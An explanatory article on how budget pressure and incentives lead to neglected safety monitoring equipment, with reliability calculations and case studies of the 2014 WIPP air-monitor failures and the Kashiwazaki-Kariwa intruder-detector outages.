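# Budget pressure and under-investment in safety monitoring equipment in high-hazard organisations

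## What safety monitoring equipment does and how it falls into neglect

High-hazard organisations run facilities such as nuclear reactors, oil refineries, offshore platforms and nuclear waste stores, where accidents are rare but can do very great harm. They depend on safety monitoring equipment, which detects a dangerous state and warns people or triggers a protective action. An air monitor samples a tunnel for radioactive dust, a level gauge shows that a tank is close to overflowing, and an intruder detector covers a fence. None of these instruments produces anything the organisation can sell. After accidents and during routine inspections, investigators have found such instruments broken, untested or years past their intended life. People often explain this by saying that managers saved money on the equipment or put output first, which is right in some cases but a much weaker explanation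 in others.

A monitor is usually one part of a larger system. In a gas detection system, a sensor measures the concentration of gas, and a logic unit compares the reading with a set limit and sounds an alarm in the control room or closes a valve if the limit is exceeded. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, count a failure at any point in such a system as a loss of safety. Worn parts can cause a failure, but so can a technician who forgets to reopen the valve between a pipe and its pressure sensor, since the sensor still works but can no longer measure the pressure in the pipe. When the instrument only gives a warning, the system also depends on a person to hear the alarm, believe it and know what to do.

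### Failures that nobody sees

When a gas detector loses its sensitivity, the plant runs as before and the control room display shows no gas, just as it would if the detector worked and the air were clean. This is a hidden failure, a fault that shows only when someone tests the instrument or a real leak occurs. *Failure Finding*, a trade article in Efficient Plant, notes that hidden failures affect only protective devices. Operators notice a failed pump during a normal shift because the flow stops and output drops, so they do not need a programme of checks to find it.

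A faulty detector may also raise an alarm when there is no gas, which stops production on many plants. Hauge and colleagues call this a "safe" failure. People usually notice it at once, and it gets attention the same day because it costs output. A dangerous failure removes protection but stays hidden, and it costs nothing until there is an accident. Designers have some control over which kind of failure occurs. If a valve needs hydraulic pressure to close, a loss of pressure disables it with no outward sign. If the pressure holds the valve open, the same loss closes it and stops the process.

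Many modern instruments check their own circuits, and an attentive operator may notice a reading that has not moved for days. Some faults escape both and have to be found by a functional test, in which someone checks that the instrument responds correctly to what it is meant to detect.

Some functional tests prove much more than others. The technical specifications of one American reactor, on file with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguish a channel test from a calibration. In a channel test, a technician injects a simulated signal and checks that the alarm or shutdown follows. In a calibration, the technician adjusts the instrument until it responds accurately to known values of the real quantity. A simulated signal can bypass the sensor, so an instrument may pass its channel test even if its sensor has drifted badly. The SINTEF handbook gives a similar example, in which a technician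 who feeds test gas into a detector through a special port will not discover that dirt has blocked the main ports, where leaking gas would have to enter.

Some of these gaps are hard to close. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, the British Health and Safety Executive's guidance for inspectors, notes that testing some components would destroy them and testing others would expose workers to pressure or toxic material. Even a complete set of signed test sheets therefore does not prove that every component works.

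### The forms that neglect takes

Deferred maintenance is repair or replacement that is due but the organisation has postponed. FASAB's *SFFAS 42* (2020), an accounting standard for US federal agencies, covers maintenance and repairs "not performed when they should have been or were scheduled to be". This wording includes work delayed for any reason, whether a lack of money or a supplier having no parts.

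The simplest form of neglect is keeping a monitor in service past the end of its working life, when its sensor has lost sensitivity and the maker may no longer sell spares. In slow repair, by contrast, the organisation knows about the fault but leaves the work order in a queue. Managers can also lengthen the interval between tests, which saves labour immediately and has no visible effect.

When an organisation cuts maintenance staff, fewer technicians have the same list of jobs, so tests and repairs run late, even if nobody has made a decision about monitors. Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* describes a similar sequence in the British North Sea of the 1990s, where low oil prices and cost-cutting programmes led to a smaller offshore workforce, then to less maintenance, then to a general decline in the state of structures and equipment.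 HSE later spent three years inspecting the installations. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reports that the inspectors rated the physical state of the plant "poor" at more than half of the sites and found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine work.

The remaining form of neglect, reliance on compensatory measures, is harder to recognise because something is visibly being done. A compensatory measure is a temporary substitute for a failed instrument, such as a guard or camera where an intruder detector has failed, or a technician who reads a gauge by hand. An NRC report on fire protection describes such measures as short-term steps until permanent repair. The commission also asks for them in security, and its *Clarification of Compensatory Measure Requirements for Physical Protection Program Deficiencies* (2017) reminded plant owners of that duty.

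Problems start when the substitute becomes permanent, because people tire and the substitute itself can be scaled back. A notice in the Federal Register (2020) relays an example from petitioners who wanted stricter rules. They wrote that in 1995 inspectors at the Waterford nuclear plant in Louisiana found that workers had rewritten the procedures so that a "continuous" fire watch meant a patrol every 15 to 20 minutes. Paperwork can also become a substitute for working equipment. In a statement quoted by Energy Voice, HSE told offshore operators to repair degraded safety-critical equipment promptly and to stop relying unduly on risk assessments and "deferral management systems".

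### How neglect changes the odds

Unavailability measures the effect of neglect on a single instrument. It is the fraction of time in which the instrument would not work if needed.

Suppose an instrument suffers hidden failures at an average rate of λ per year, and technicians test it every T years. Right after a successful test it works. The chance that it has failed by a time t later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small. Over the interval this chance climbs from zero to about λT, so its average is half of that, λT/2. The same result follows from counting faults. A fault is about equally likely to begin at any moment between two tests, so it lasts T/2 on average before anyone finds it, and there are λ faults a year. Once a technician has found the fault, the instrument stays out of service for the mean repair time R, which adds λR:

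**U ≈ λT/2 + λR**

As an illustration, suppose an instrument has 0.5 hidden failures a year, a high rate that makes the arithmetic easy to see. With monthly tests (T = 1/12), the first term is 0.5 × 1/24, or about 2 percent. With six-monthly tests it is about 12 percent (12.5 by the approximation, 11.5 by the exact formula). These are averages, and on the day before a six-monthly test the chance that the instrument has failed is above 20 percent. A one-day repair adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the average, and a thirty-day repair adds about 4 points, whatever the test interval.

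Reliability engineers often treat the repair term as minor. Hauge and colleagues keep it separate from the unavailability caused by undetected faults because repair time is usually much shorter than the test interval, and because operators who know of a fault can take precautions or shut the process down. Neither assumption is safe on a neglected plant. With monthly tests, a fault goes undetected for about fifteen days on average, so a repair that takes longer than that adds more unavailability than the undetected fault did. The precaution may be only a patrol every 20 minutes.

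Keeping old instruments raises λ in the formula, testing less often raises T, slow repair raises R, and having fewer maintenance staff tends to raise both T and R. A compensatory measure replaces the instrument without changing U, so its value depends entirely on how well the guard or the camera does the job. The formula omits faults that no test can show, such as the blocked port, which add a fixed amount that more frequent testing does not reduce. It also omits the hours in which the instrument is out of service for testing, and course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare add a term for these. A plant can therefore test too often, though plants are seldom criticised for this.

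If technicians stop testing altogether, the approximation is no longer accurate and the exact formula is needed. The example instrument has a 63 percent chance of having failed after two years without a test, and an 86 percent chance after four years.

### What a second instrument buys

The usual defence is to install two instruments, either of which can raise the alarm alone. If their failures are independent and technicians test both on the same day, the chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², and its average over the test interval T is (λT)²/3. For two of the example instruments tested every six months, that average is 2.1 percent, the same as for a single instrument tested every month.

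A second detector adds less protection when the same cause can disable both. Two detectors in the same dusty tunnel clog together, two from the same delivery age together, and a technician with a faulty procedure will miscalibrate both in one morning. Engineers use β for the share of failures that come from a shared cause. For these failures the pair behaves like a single instrument, so they contribute βλT/2 to the average probability that both detectors are out of action, and the second detector does nothing to reduce that contribution.

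| Illustrative unavailability (λ = 0.5 a year, repair time left out) | Monthly tests | Six-monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| Two, fully independent | 0.06% | 2.1% |
| Two, 15% of failures shared | 0.35% | 3.4% |
| Two, all failures shared | 2.1% | 12.5% |

The 15 percent figure comes from *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, in which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the hidden dangerous failures by cause. They proposed a β of 15 percent for gas detectors, up from 7 percent in the industry's 2013 data handbook, and concluded that earlier reliability predictions for duplicated systems may have been too optimistic. Results varied widely between installations, with no shared failures in some equipment groups, so the 15 percent average may fit a given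 site badly. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) has since updated the handbook's values using a larger body of field data.

In the 2015 study, dirty lenses put four gas detectors out of action. A mistake in a test procedure left one detector, and possibly about ten others, wrongly calibrated. One installation had an old type of flame detector that should have signalled its own faults but did not. The researchers counted 34 of these hidden failures, and the operator replaced every detector of that type.

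Comparing two instruments will not always expose a shared fault, because detectors that drift together still give matching readings. Another set of reactor specifications filed with the NRC justifies annual calibration as a way to catch long-term drift that routine comparison between channels misses. Deferring that calibration can therefore remove much of the benefit of buying a second instrument.

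### Three separate claims

Accounts of accidents tend to combine three claims: that the organisation neglected the instrument, that it did so because of money, and that the neglect caused the harm or made it worse. Each claim needs its own evidence, because proving one does not prove the next. The following sections therefore assess the three claims separately for each case.

Neglect is usually the easiest to establish, because maintenance records give the dates of the last test, any fault report and any repair.

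It is much harder to show that neglect resulted from a lack of money. One gas detector in the 2015 study failed because its filter had clogged, which happened because the maintenance procedure did not include a filter check. Hauge and colleagues give no sign that anyone had left the check out to save money, and the operator added it afterwards. Oil prices are a poor guide too. Lean years coincided with thin maintenance in the North Sea in the 1990s, but OE Digital's *Tackling the backlog*, using figures from the trade body Oil & Gas UK, shows the backlog of safety-critical work rising from roughly 1,950 hours per installation in 2009 to 8,900 in 2014, through years when oil sold at about 100 dollars a barrel. (Those hours cover valves and structures as well as monitors, and changes in reporting may explain part of the rise.) High revenue does not rule out a financial motive, since an hour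 of lost production costs more when oil prices are high, and a manager may put off a shutdown for that reason. Settling a particular case would take a document in which someone asks for the spending and someone else refuses or postpones it because of cost, or a bonus scheme that rewards output and ignores the state of the instruments.

Claiming that a broken monitor contributed to harm requires judging what would have happened if it had worked. The claim holds only if a working monitor could have detected the danger early enough for someone to act, and someone would probably have acted. In some accidents, a monitor was broken but would have made no difference even if it had worked.

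The reverse, serious neglect with no accident, is far more common. Suppose a dangerous leak occurs once in a hundred years on average. If the example instrument is tested monthly, a leak without warning should happen about once in 4,800 years. If it is tested every six months, the figure is about once in 800 years. The risk is six times higher, but the staff of any one plant will almost certainly retire without seeing such a leak. The calculation assumes that leaks are no more likely while the detector is not working. An organisation that neglects its detectors may well neglect its pipes too, in which case the real risk is higher and it is harder to tell afterwards which neglect caused the damage.

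## The air monitors at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, 2014

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a mine in the salt beds near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where the US Department of Energy buries plutonium- and americium-contaminated waste from its nuclear weapons programme. The disposal rooms are 2,150 feet (about 655 metres) underground and received their first waste in 1999. The department oversees the site through its Carlsbad Field Office, and in 2014 it paid a contractor, Nuclear Waste Partnership, to run it. On 14 February that year, a drum of waste broke open underground and some of its contents escaped to the surface. The investigation board published its findings in two phases. The first report, the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), covers how the contamination left the mine and the condition of each air monitor.

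### From the monitor to the filters

Fans on the surface draw air down three shafts, through the mine and up a fourth. In normal operation this air goes straight into the atmosphere. The plant has filters that catch nearly all radioactive dust, but they can take only 60,000 cubic feet of air a minute, while normal ventilation moves 425,000. To stay within that limit, the first design had crews mine and handle waste at different times, and all the air would pass through the filters while they handled waste. Mining then expanded, the vehicles needed more fresh air, and the plant added large fans that blow directly into the atmosphere. After that, the filters were used only when something switched them on.

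A continuous air monitor does that job. It stands in the tunnel that carries air out of the panel, the block of rooms that crews are filling with waste. It draws air through a small filter and measures the radiation from the dust that collects on it. Its alarm levels are multiples of the "derived air concentration", the level at which a worker who breathed the air for a full working year would reach the annual limit. At 50 times that level, the large fans stop, dampers close off the unfiltered route, doors underground shut to confine the airflow, and a smaller fan starts pulling the air through the main filters.

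By 2014 this sequence was no longer fully automatic. A flow sensor kept failing in the salty air, so for about ten years operators had needed to walk to the smaller fan and open its inlet damper by hand. One underground regulator had lost its remote control about a year before the accident, and crews closed it on their way out. In January 2013 the switch to filters failed its test three weeks in a row.

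### The night of 14 February

Waste handling had stopped on 5 February, when a salt truck caught fire underground. Nobody was in the mine on the night of the 14th, but eleven people were working on the surface. At 23:13 the only monitor in service underground, CAM-151, gave its first alarm. A minute later it read 332 times the derived air concentration, and the fans began to switch over. The shift manager happened to be outside near the fan building, because guards had reported a flash and arcing noises at the electrical substation. He heard the fan start and opened the damper.

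The board reported that the whole switch took 56 seconds, though its chronology also lists a radio call about the damper ten minutes after the alarm. The difference probably mattered little, because at the lower airflow the contaminated air took up to half an hour to reach the filters.

At 23:42 the control room operator disabled the monitor, which was signalling a malfunction. Staff suspected a clogged filter. The monitor's reading had reached about 208,000 times the derived air concentration before he switched it off. After that, nobody had a live reading of radioactivity in the mine or the exhaust. Staff told the board that disabling a monitor in this condition had become standard practice, so it did not occur to them that the alarm might be real.

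The on-call radiation technician did not answer the phone. The radiological control manager misunderstood what the operator told him and decided to wait until morning. He changed the first sample filter at 06:37 and found heavy contamination on it. Around the same time, the night staff went home without a contamination check and the day shift arrived. At 09:15 staff had a result from the sampler downstream of the exhaust filters, the first sign that contamination had reached the atmosphere. The order to take shelter came at 09:34, more than ten hours after the alarm. By 28 March, 21 people had tested positive for low-level internal contamination, and samplers outside the site had detected traces of plutonium and americium, well below a hazardous level.

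Contamination bypassed the filters by leaking through the two large dampers that close off the unfiltered route. Their design allowed each to leak up to 1,000 cubic feet a minute, salt had corroded them, and nobody had tested their actual leakage. The Department of Energy board roughly estimated that the filters still caught 99.5 percent of the airborne material. On that estimate, about 200 times as much would have reached the atmosphere if the large fans had kept running. The one monitor in service therefore prevented most of the harm the release could have done outside the mine.

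CAM-151 had been back in service for only two days when the drum broke open. On 6 February, the day after the truck fire, the contractor issued an operating order that let the mine run with unfiltered ventilation and no monitor. This lasted until 10 February, when CAM-151 failed a functional test. The mine then ran on filtered ventilation until technicians returned the monitor to service on 12 February. The board concluded that the consequences for workers and people off the site would have been more serious if the drum had broken open between 6 and 10 February. Anyone underground would have breathed contaminated air without knowing it until staff read the next morning's sample.

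### How the monitors fell into this state

The site bought its underground monitors in the 1990s and first used them on the surface to measure exhaust air. Staff removed them from the exhaust system in 1995 and 1996, and in 1998 the federal environmental regulator concluded that live monitoring there was not required. The monitors then went to the building where workers unload the waste. In 2006 the site bought newer monitors for that building and moved the old ones underground, where two began operating in 2007 and two more in 2009. The oldest instruments were therefore in the dirtiest air, although they were designed for relatively dust-free conditions.

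Salt dust settled on the detector heads, most often causing a hidden failure in which the monitor no longer responded properly to alpha radiation, the kind that plutonium gives off. The mechanism that advances the filter also failed repeatedly. In its annual radiation-protection report for 2012, the site put the downtime at 30 percent. The monitors must have been out of service more often than that, since such a figure leaves out hidden failures.

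Four monitors were underground on the night of the release.

| Monitor | Location | Condition on 14 February 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| CAM-149 | Panel 6, already filled | Off, with faulty readings |
| CAM-150 | Panel 6, already filled | Working, but switched off |
| CAM-151 | Panel 7, in use | In service since 12 February, after failing a test on the 10th |
| CAM-152 | Panel 7, in use | Out of service |

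Panel 7 was supposed to have two monitors. Crews began placing waste there on 26 September 2013. In the about 19 weeks between that day and the truck fire, CAM-152 was in service for three days. The board asked for a record of a functional test done before CAM-152 went into service in October, but did not receive one.

The control-room log for CAM-151 shows only one interruption over the same period, lasting 20 hours. But the log records only whether a monitor was in use, and CAM-151 failed its functional test five days after the period ended. Without regular tests, there is no way to tell whether smoke or soot from the truck fire fouled it in those five days or whether it had already been insensitive for weeks.

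On 20 February 2013 someone submitted a WIPP Form, the site's standard problem report, about the reliability of the monitors. Managers planned some action for 2014 but had taken no effective action by the time of the release, almost a year after the report. Staff had to switch the mine's ventilation to filters by hand seven times in 2013 because a monitor had malfunctioned. The board connected these episodes with the disbelief in the alarm on the night of the release. The dust that made the monitors miss radiation also caused false alarms, and operators learned to treat an alarm as a fault.

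### A test that could stop the work

Crews could handle waste only while at least one monitor was in service in their work area. The site's procedures also required a functional test of each monitor every month, but maintenance records do not show that technicians kept to this interval. Staff said in interviews that they had sometimes put off a test because they feared that the monitor would fail it and waste emplacement would have to stop. The board found the same reason in workers' problem reports. It also concluded that people delayed tests knowing that the monitor probably could not do its job.

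Under the rule, a monitor with a hidden failure counted as in service until a functional test exposed the failure, and work then had to stop the same day. Leaving the monitor untested had no consequences unless a drum leaked. The rule was meant to protect workers, but it gave the people who applied it a reason not to test the monitor.

With CAM-152 out of service, every test of CAM-151 could halt waste handling. Had the site repaired CAM-152, technicians could have tested one monitor while crews kept working under the protection of the other, which would have avoided most of that disruption.

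Even the tests that did take place showed less than they seemed to. Technicians had worked out a way to clean the detector head without removing it, and they usually did so just before the functional test. Cleaning a dusty detector is sensible maintenance, but passing a test straight afterwards shows only that the monitor works when clean, not whether it could have detected a release the day before.

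The evidence for the delayed tests consists of interviews, problem reports and gaps in the maintenance records. It is good evidence of the motive, since staff had little to gain by admitting it, but it does not establish how often tests were delayed.

### The lowest safety classification

Department of Energy nuclear sites rank equipment by how much the safety analysis depends on it. "Safety class" equipment protects the public, "safety significant" equipment protects workers or provides an important extra layer of defence, and the lowest rank is "balance of plant". For the higher ranks, the site's formal safety requirements specify when equipment must be working and how often staff must test it. WIPP's monitors were balance of plant. An operating checklist required a working monitor, but the formal safety requirements set no operating conditions or tests for the monitors.

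The low rank followed from the site's accident analysis. The analysts had judged that a roof fall onto stacked drums could cause a large release, and they counted on weekly roof inspections to prevent it. They assumed that this left only small releases, for which the safety case required neither the filters nor the monitors that switched them on. In 2005 the site's safety documents still ranked the underground ventilation as safety significant, but not the filters. A 2008 revision downgraded the ventilation to balance of plant. A 2013 revision left out a roof fall in an active panel, which the contractor later admitted was a mistake, and the field office approved the document without noticing the omission.

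Because of the low rank, the contractor could take the monitors out of service without approval from the department or even its own nuclear safety staff. It did so with the order of 6 February, which the nuclear safety staff did not review. The contractor had issued no other long-term or daily order affecting the monitors in the previous three years. The same ranking also explains why the dampers leaked, since they did not have to meet the nuclear industry's code for ventilation equipment.

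Cost does not appear as a reason in this chain. Staffing may have played a part, since another reviewer might have caught the errors. The field office's senior adviser on safety documents retired in 2010, and none of the people who filled the role from 2011 on had a nuclear safety qualification. An employee whose main job was overseeing radiation protection also led the reviews of these documents. The Department of Energy board concluded that the field office had too few nuclear safety staff. However, more reviewers might still have accepted the argument about roof inspections.

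### The dispute over money

*NEW MEXICO* (Schneider and Fletcher, 2014), an article in the trade newsletter Weapons Complex Monitor, set out the competing claims about the site's budget six weeks after the release. The department's proposed budget for maintenance and repair at the Carlsbad Field Office fell from about $16.2 million in the 2009 fiscal year to about $10.4 million in 2013, a drop of 36 percent. The office's total budget request fell by only about 6 percent, from $211.5 million to $198 million. Over the same years, the department wanted the site to take more waste, first from the Savannah River site in South Carolina and then from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

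A spokesman for the department replied that the maintenance figures in the requests were early estimates of routine work, and that actual maintenance spending had risen by 32 percent between 2009 and 2013. Congress had also given the site more than the department requested. Dave Huizenga, who led the department's cleanup programme, said "This is not a money issue" and held the contractor responsible.

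Both sets of figures can be correct, because one is a forecast and the other is what the site spent. Neither shows whether the spending was enough. Salt corrodes the equipment and the plant was ageing, so costs could have risen by more than 32 percent. Maintenance spending also includes emergency repairs as well as routine care, and the figures do not separate the monitors from everything else on the site that needs repair.

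State and local officials blamed the department. Ryan Flynn, New Mexico's environment secretary, said that WIPP was "left fighting over table scraps". John Heaton, who headed the Carlsbad mayor's nuclear task force, called the maintenance money inadequate and pointed to a ten-year maintenance plan that the field office had drawn up in late 2013 and local officials had used to lobby for funds. The plan is evidence that people at the site saw a need for more money, but it came only months before the accident, so it doesn't explain why the monitors had been unreliable for at least a year. Officials on both sides also had their own interests, since Huizenga's office was responsible for the funding and Flynn and Heaton wanted more of it for their state and town.

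The board's report, dated the following month, does not fit Huizenga's account well. The board concluded that headquarters had failed to give WIPP adequate resources, including staff, expertise and budget. It also found that people at the site tolerated broken equipment or justified it, for example by citing a lack of funding. But these findings concern the site as a whole and do not show that a request for new monitors was refused.

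One of the old monitors, CAM-150, gives reason to doubt that a lack of money was the main problem. On 28 January 2014 staff identified it as a possible replacement for CAM-152. The site already owned it, and it worked but was standing unused in the panel that crews had just finished filling. It was still there, switched off, on the night of the release. The truck fire stopped normal work a week after staff identified it, which partly excuses the delay. But CAM-152 had by then been out of action for most of four months, and moving a monitor between panels, as the site had done before, would have cost very little.

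The incentives to put waste disposal first explain more. Heaton told Schneider and Fletcher that "the contracts are driven by putting waste in the hole", and that they did not reward the contractor for the state of its equipment. This is a critic's description, but the board found behaviour consistent with it. The contractor gave repairs due priority only when a fault immediately affected waste emplacement. Staff used the word "operations" mainly for waste handling, and said staffing depended on the shipment schedule. In 2013 managers cancelled 18 emergency drills and exercises because of their effect on operations. With these priorities, the contractor might well have spent a larger maintenance budget on hoists and trucks before monitors.

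Another incentive discouraged people from reporting faults. When the department assessed contractors for performance fees and new contracts, it considered how many incidents and deficiencies they had reported. The board concluded that this drove contractors to keep quiet to avoid a poor score. In a 2012 survey, 40 percent of the contractor's employees and almost 60 percent of the field office's were reluctant to raise problems. Workers also told the board that anyone who submitted a problem report could expect undesirable jobs for a couple of weeks. Managers therefore probably heard about fewer faults than there were, which would have weakened any request for money to fix them.

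### What better monitors could have changed

The board at first suspected a roof fall or a loose roof bolt. After teams re-entered the mine, the evidence pointed to a single drum, which a technical team identified as number 68660, according to a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Los Alamos had processed the drum in December 2013. It held nitrate salts mixed with an organic absorbent, and these reacted, gave off heat and breached the drum. The board's second report, described in World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* (2015), blamed failings by both contractors and federal offices and called the release preventable. The board also ruled out the truck fire as a cause, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Accident Investigation Board Concludes*.

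Neither perfect monitors nor the roof inspections on which the safety case relied would have prevented this reaction. The leak came through the dampers, and the neglect of the monitors did not delay the switch to filters, because CAM-151 worked when it was needed.

The neglect probably slowed the response. A working CAM-152 would have sampled the same exhaust air, and two simultaneous alarms would have been much harder to dismiss as a fault. Fewer past false alarms would also have helped. Someone might then have ordered people to shelter during the night, and the night shift would not have gone home unchecked. Some of the 21 people might have avoided contamination, but nobody can say how many because the measurements do not show when each of them inhaled it.

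On 6 March, after the accident, workers sealed the leaking dampers with foam. The board told the contractor to reconsider the safety classification of the monitors and the ventilation, and to write requirements that matched the new classification. It also called for reliable live monitoring with a backup, so that protection would no longer depend on a single monitor. Later that year, inspectors found monitoring and sampling devices in place and operating around the site for the return underground (EPA, 2014).

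The contractor also kept the ventilation running through the filters and proposed requiring a nuclear safety review before any change to this arrangement. This meant that filtration no longer depended on a monitor to switch it on, but it cut the mine's airflow to about a seventh of normal, leaving much less air for mining and for the vehicles that carry salt and waste.

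## The intruder detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2011–2026

At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a nuclear power station on Japan's west coast, investigators could trace the link between the state of the monitors and the budget to particular decisions, whereas at WIPP it has to be inferred from general findings. The station belongs to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owns the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its intruder detectors alert the guards' control room when someone crosses the site boundary, to protect against sabotage and theft of nuclear material. In early 2021, with all seven reactors shut down, TEPCO told the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that detectors in more than a dozen places were out of order. The longest outage had lasted about 11 months.

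TEPCO, the NRA, and a committee of outside experts that TEPCO appointed each investigated. Most of the dates come from TEPCO's *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021), which also covers an operator who entered a control room using a colleague's pass in September 2020.

### From leasing to buying

A specialist contractor, Japan Nuclear Security System (JNSS), had leased security equipment to the plant and maintained it since 1984, before the first fuel arrived. When a detector failed, staff asked JNSS to repair it, and a fixed payment covered the work.

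In 2011 a department manager at the plant renewed the lease on the old intruder detectors instead of replacing them. TEPCO attributes this to the state of its business after the Fukushima accident. The director of the plant's safety centre later leased the same equipment again without a technical review, and by about 2015 it was older than the equipment at TEPCO's other plants. Money was one reason for keeping it, and another was that the plant gave priority to the additional security equipment the regulator was asking for.

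The next decision was openly about cost. TEPCO had set up a "survival cost reduction committee" in 2012, and in 2014 gave it a subcommittee, chaired by a vice-president, to look for savings in technical work. In 2015 the subcommittee approved a plan to end the leases and have the plant own its detectors, because TEPCO needed to reduce the fees. There was a reasonable case for this, since TEPCO was paying rent on equipment that had outlived its original lease, and staff found leasing inflexible when something needed replacing. The plan also included replacing the detectors, but from 2019, as leases ran out, the plant instead bought the old ones from JNSS and kept using them.

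Lease payments fell from about ¥1.34 billion under 14 contracts in the 2015 fiscal year to about ¥130 million under three contracts in 2020. TEPCO saved less than the difference because it had to pay for the equipment it took over.

JNSS objected that the lease and the maintenance contract belonged together. It depended on income from the lease fees and warned that without them it might not be able to maintain the quality of its work. The plant's managers replied that the contracts were separate and that the dependence on lease income was a flaw in JNSS's own finances. They may well have been right, but the technicians still needed another source of funding. TEPCO's payments for maintenance stayed roughly level from 2015, so nothing replaced the lost income. The managers believed they could prevent a decline in quality by reorganising maintenance themselves, but TEPCO later found no evidence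 that they had reviewed how to do so.

In June 2018, at JNSS's request, the plant began to order each repair in writing and pay for it separately, which gave its small security group more paperwork. In May 2019 the plant cut the list of regular inspections and moved to condition-based maintenance, in which technicians would service a detector when its condition seemed to require it. In June 2019, after the head of the security group scaled back the maintenance contract, JNSS reduced its local staff from six to three. Technicians now had to travel from Tokyo for the first response to a fault.

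Condition-based maintenance can work well if technicians measure how far equipment has deteriorated and have criteria for when to act, but the plant had set no such criteria. In the NRA's *Results of the Additional Inspection* (2023), inspectors concluded that the plant was in practice repairing detectors only after they failed. One worker told them that the reduced inspections had made it impossible to spot early signs of deterioration. TEPCO found no record that anyone had evaluated how the change would affect the quality of the equipment.

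### Old detectors and slow repairs

TEPCO compared the plant with its other two nuclear sites for the 2020 fiscal year. The amounts of equipment and numbers of failures are relative to Fukushima Daini, the smallest of the three.

| Intruder detectors | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | about 15 | about 7 | about 10 |
| Amount of equipment | 1.61 | 1.72 | 1 |
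| Failures | 2.62 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Failures per unit of equipment | 1.63 | 0.63 | 1 |
| JNSS engineers on site | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Spare parts | few | many | many |

Each engineer at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa therefore had about four times as many failures to deal with as an engineer at either of the other plants. The failures probably had other causes besides age. The site is large, with a long coastline, and its detectors are exposed to snow, blown sand and salt. The NRA's inspectors found that TEPCO had not chosen equipment to suit these conditions, which also led to many false alarms.

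Repairs taking more than three days began in the 2016 fiscal year, and repairs taking more than 30 days became more common from 2019. The cuts of 2018 and 2019 therefore cannot have started the problem, but they may have made it worse. JNSS's lease income had been falling since 2016, and the detectors were already old.

Ordering practices caused further delay. Staff told the NRA that they could not place an order until the next monthly budget meeting. If faults occur at random through the month, such a rule adds about 15 days to the average repair time. Security staff also tended to wait until several detectors had failed and order the repairs together, so the first to fail went unrepaired longest. Both practices increase R, the repair time in the unavailability formula given earlier.

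TEPCO could repair the detectors much faster when it had to. It reported that it had fixed every known fault by 5 March 2021, three weeks after it first gave the regulator a list. Between April and September it restored every failed detector within a day. It did not complete its long-term replacement plan until November, so the speed of repair cannot have depended mainly on the age of the detectors. TEPCO had changed its maintenance contracts and, with the regulator watching, no longer put off repairs.

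### Twelve, fifteen or sixteen

Published accounts give different numbers of defective locations. The chronology in the Independent Verification Committee's *Verification Report* (2021) shows that most of these numbers are successive counts. The chronology, by a committee that TEPCO had appointed under a former chief prosecutor, begins on 27 January 2021, when a contractor's worker accidentally damaged a detector. The NRA then asked about the others. On 12 February TEPCO reported faults in 12 places, and within a week it raised the total to 15. Inspectors who visited from 21 February counted 16 sections of the boundary with failed detectors.

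TEPCO believed it had adequate substitutes for the detectors at all 15 places. The regulator judged them inadequate at ten, and at six of those the shortfall had lasted more than 30 days. When inspectors asked about earlier years, they learned of several other long outages between January 2018 and March 2020.

TEPCO found no sign of illegal entry at the locations where detectors had failed. This is only limited reassurance, because those detectors were supposed to register any intruder.

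On 16 March the NRA provisionally rated the failures "red", the most serious of its four grades, and TEPCO did not contest the rating. The regulator had already moved the plant in February from category 1, in which it trusts the operator to correct its own problems, to category 2 because of the misused pass. A week after the red rating, it moved the plant to category 4, for lasting or serious deterioration. On 14 April it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there until the plant was back in category 1, which meant TEPCO could not load fuel into a reactor to prepare it for a restart.

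### A temporary substitute that became permanent

The security group knew which detectors had failed and reported each fault to the regulator. Japanese rules require prompt repair of a failed detector and extra surveillance in the meantime. The group did not hurry to make repairs because most members thought they were less urgent while cameras and guards were serving the same purpose. No internal rule set a deadline for repairs or specified exactly what the extra surveillance had to include. New staff learned the practice by word of mouth.

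An intruder detector alerts a guard when someone enters the area it covers. If a camera is used in place of a failed detector, a guard has to watch the screen and notice the intruder. Each failure adds another view to watch, so when ten detectors have failed, a guard has ten extra views and can give each one less attention. Camera surveillance therefore becomes less effective as more detectors fail and the plant relies on it more.

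The NRA's *Interim Summary of the Additional Inspection* (2022) compared how Japanese nuclear operators responded when the number of views on their monitoring screens increased. At other plants, the staff watching the screens gave up their other duties, and managers brought in more people. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the staff watching the screens kept their other duties and got no reinforcements. They worked in a cramped control room with small screens. Since about early 2019, some of TEPCO's guards had wondered whether anyone could properly watch so many views.

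Managers did not check how cameras were being used in place of the detectors. One told TEPCO's investigators that he had learned of the practice but had never seen it done. The official responsible for the plant's security had another job and spent about a fifth of his time on security. He visited the control room roughly once a quarter, and senior managers from the plant and head office hardly ever went.

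The security group also mistook the regulator's silence for approval. It had sent a notice of each failure by email or fax and a monthly report on the substitute measures, and had heard no objection. Toyoshi Fuketa, then chairman of the NRA, accepted part of the blame at a press conference in April 2022, saying that the regulator's own involvement in security had been too lax. Years passed without a break-in or an objection, the kind of experience that Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance describes.

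Staff had a more immediate reason to put off repairing the detectors. One told NRA inspectors that repairs to the entry gates had high priority because a faulty gate made people queue, while other security equipment had low priority. A broken detector inconvenienced only the guards who had to watch another screen, whereas a broken gate delayed hundreds of workers the same morning.

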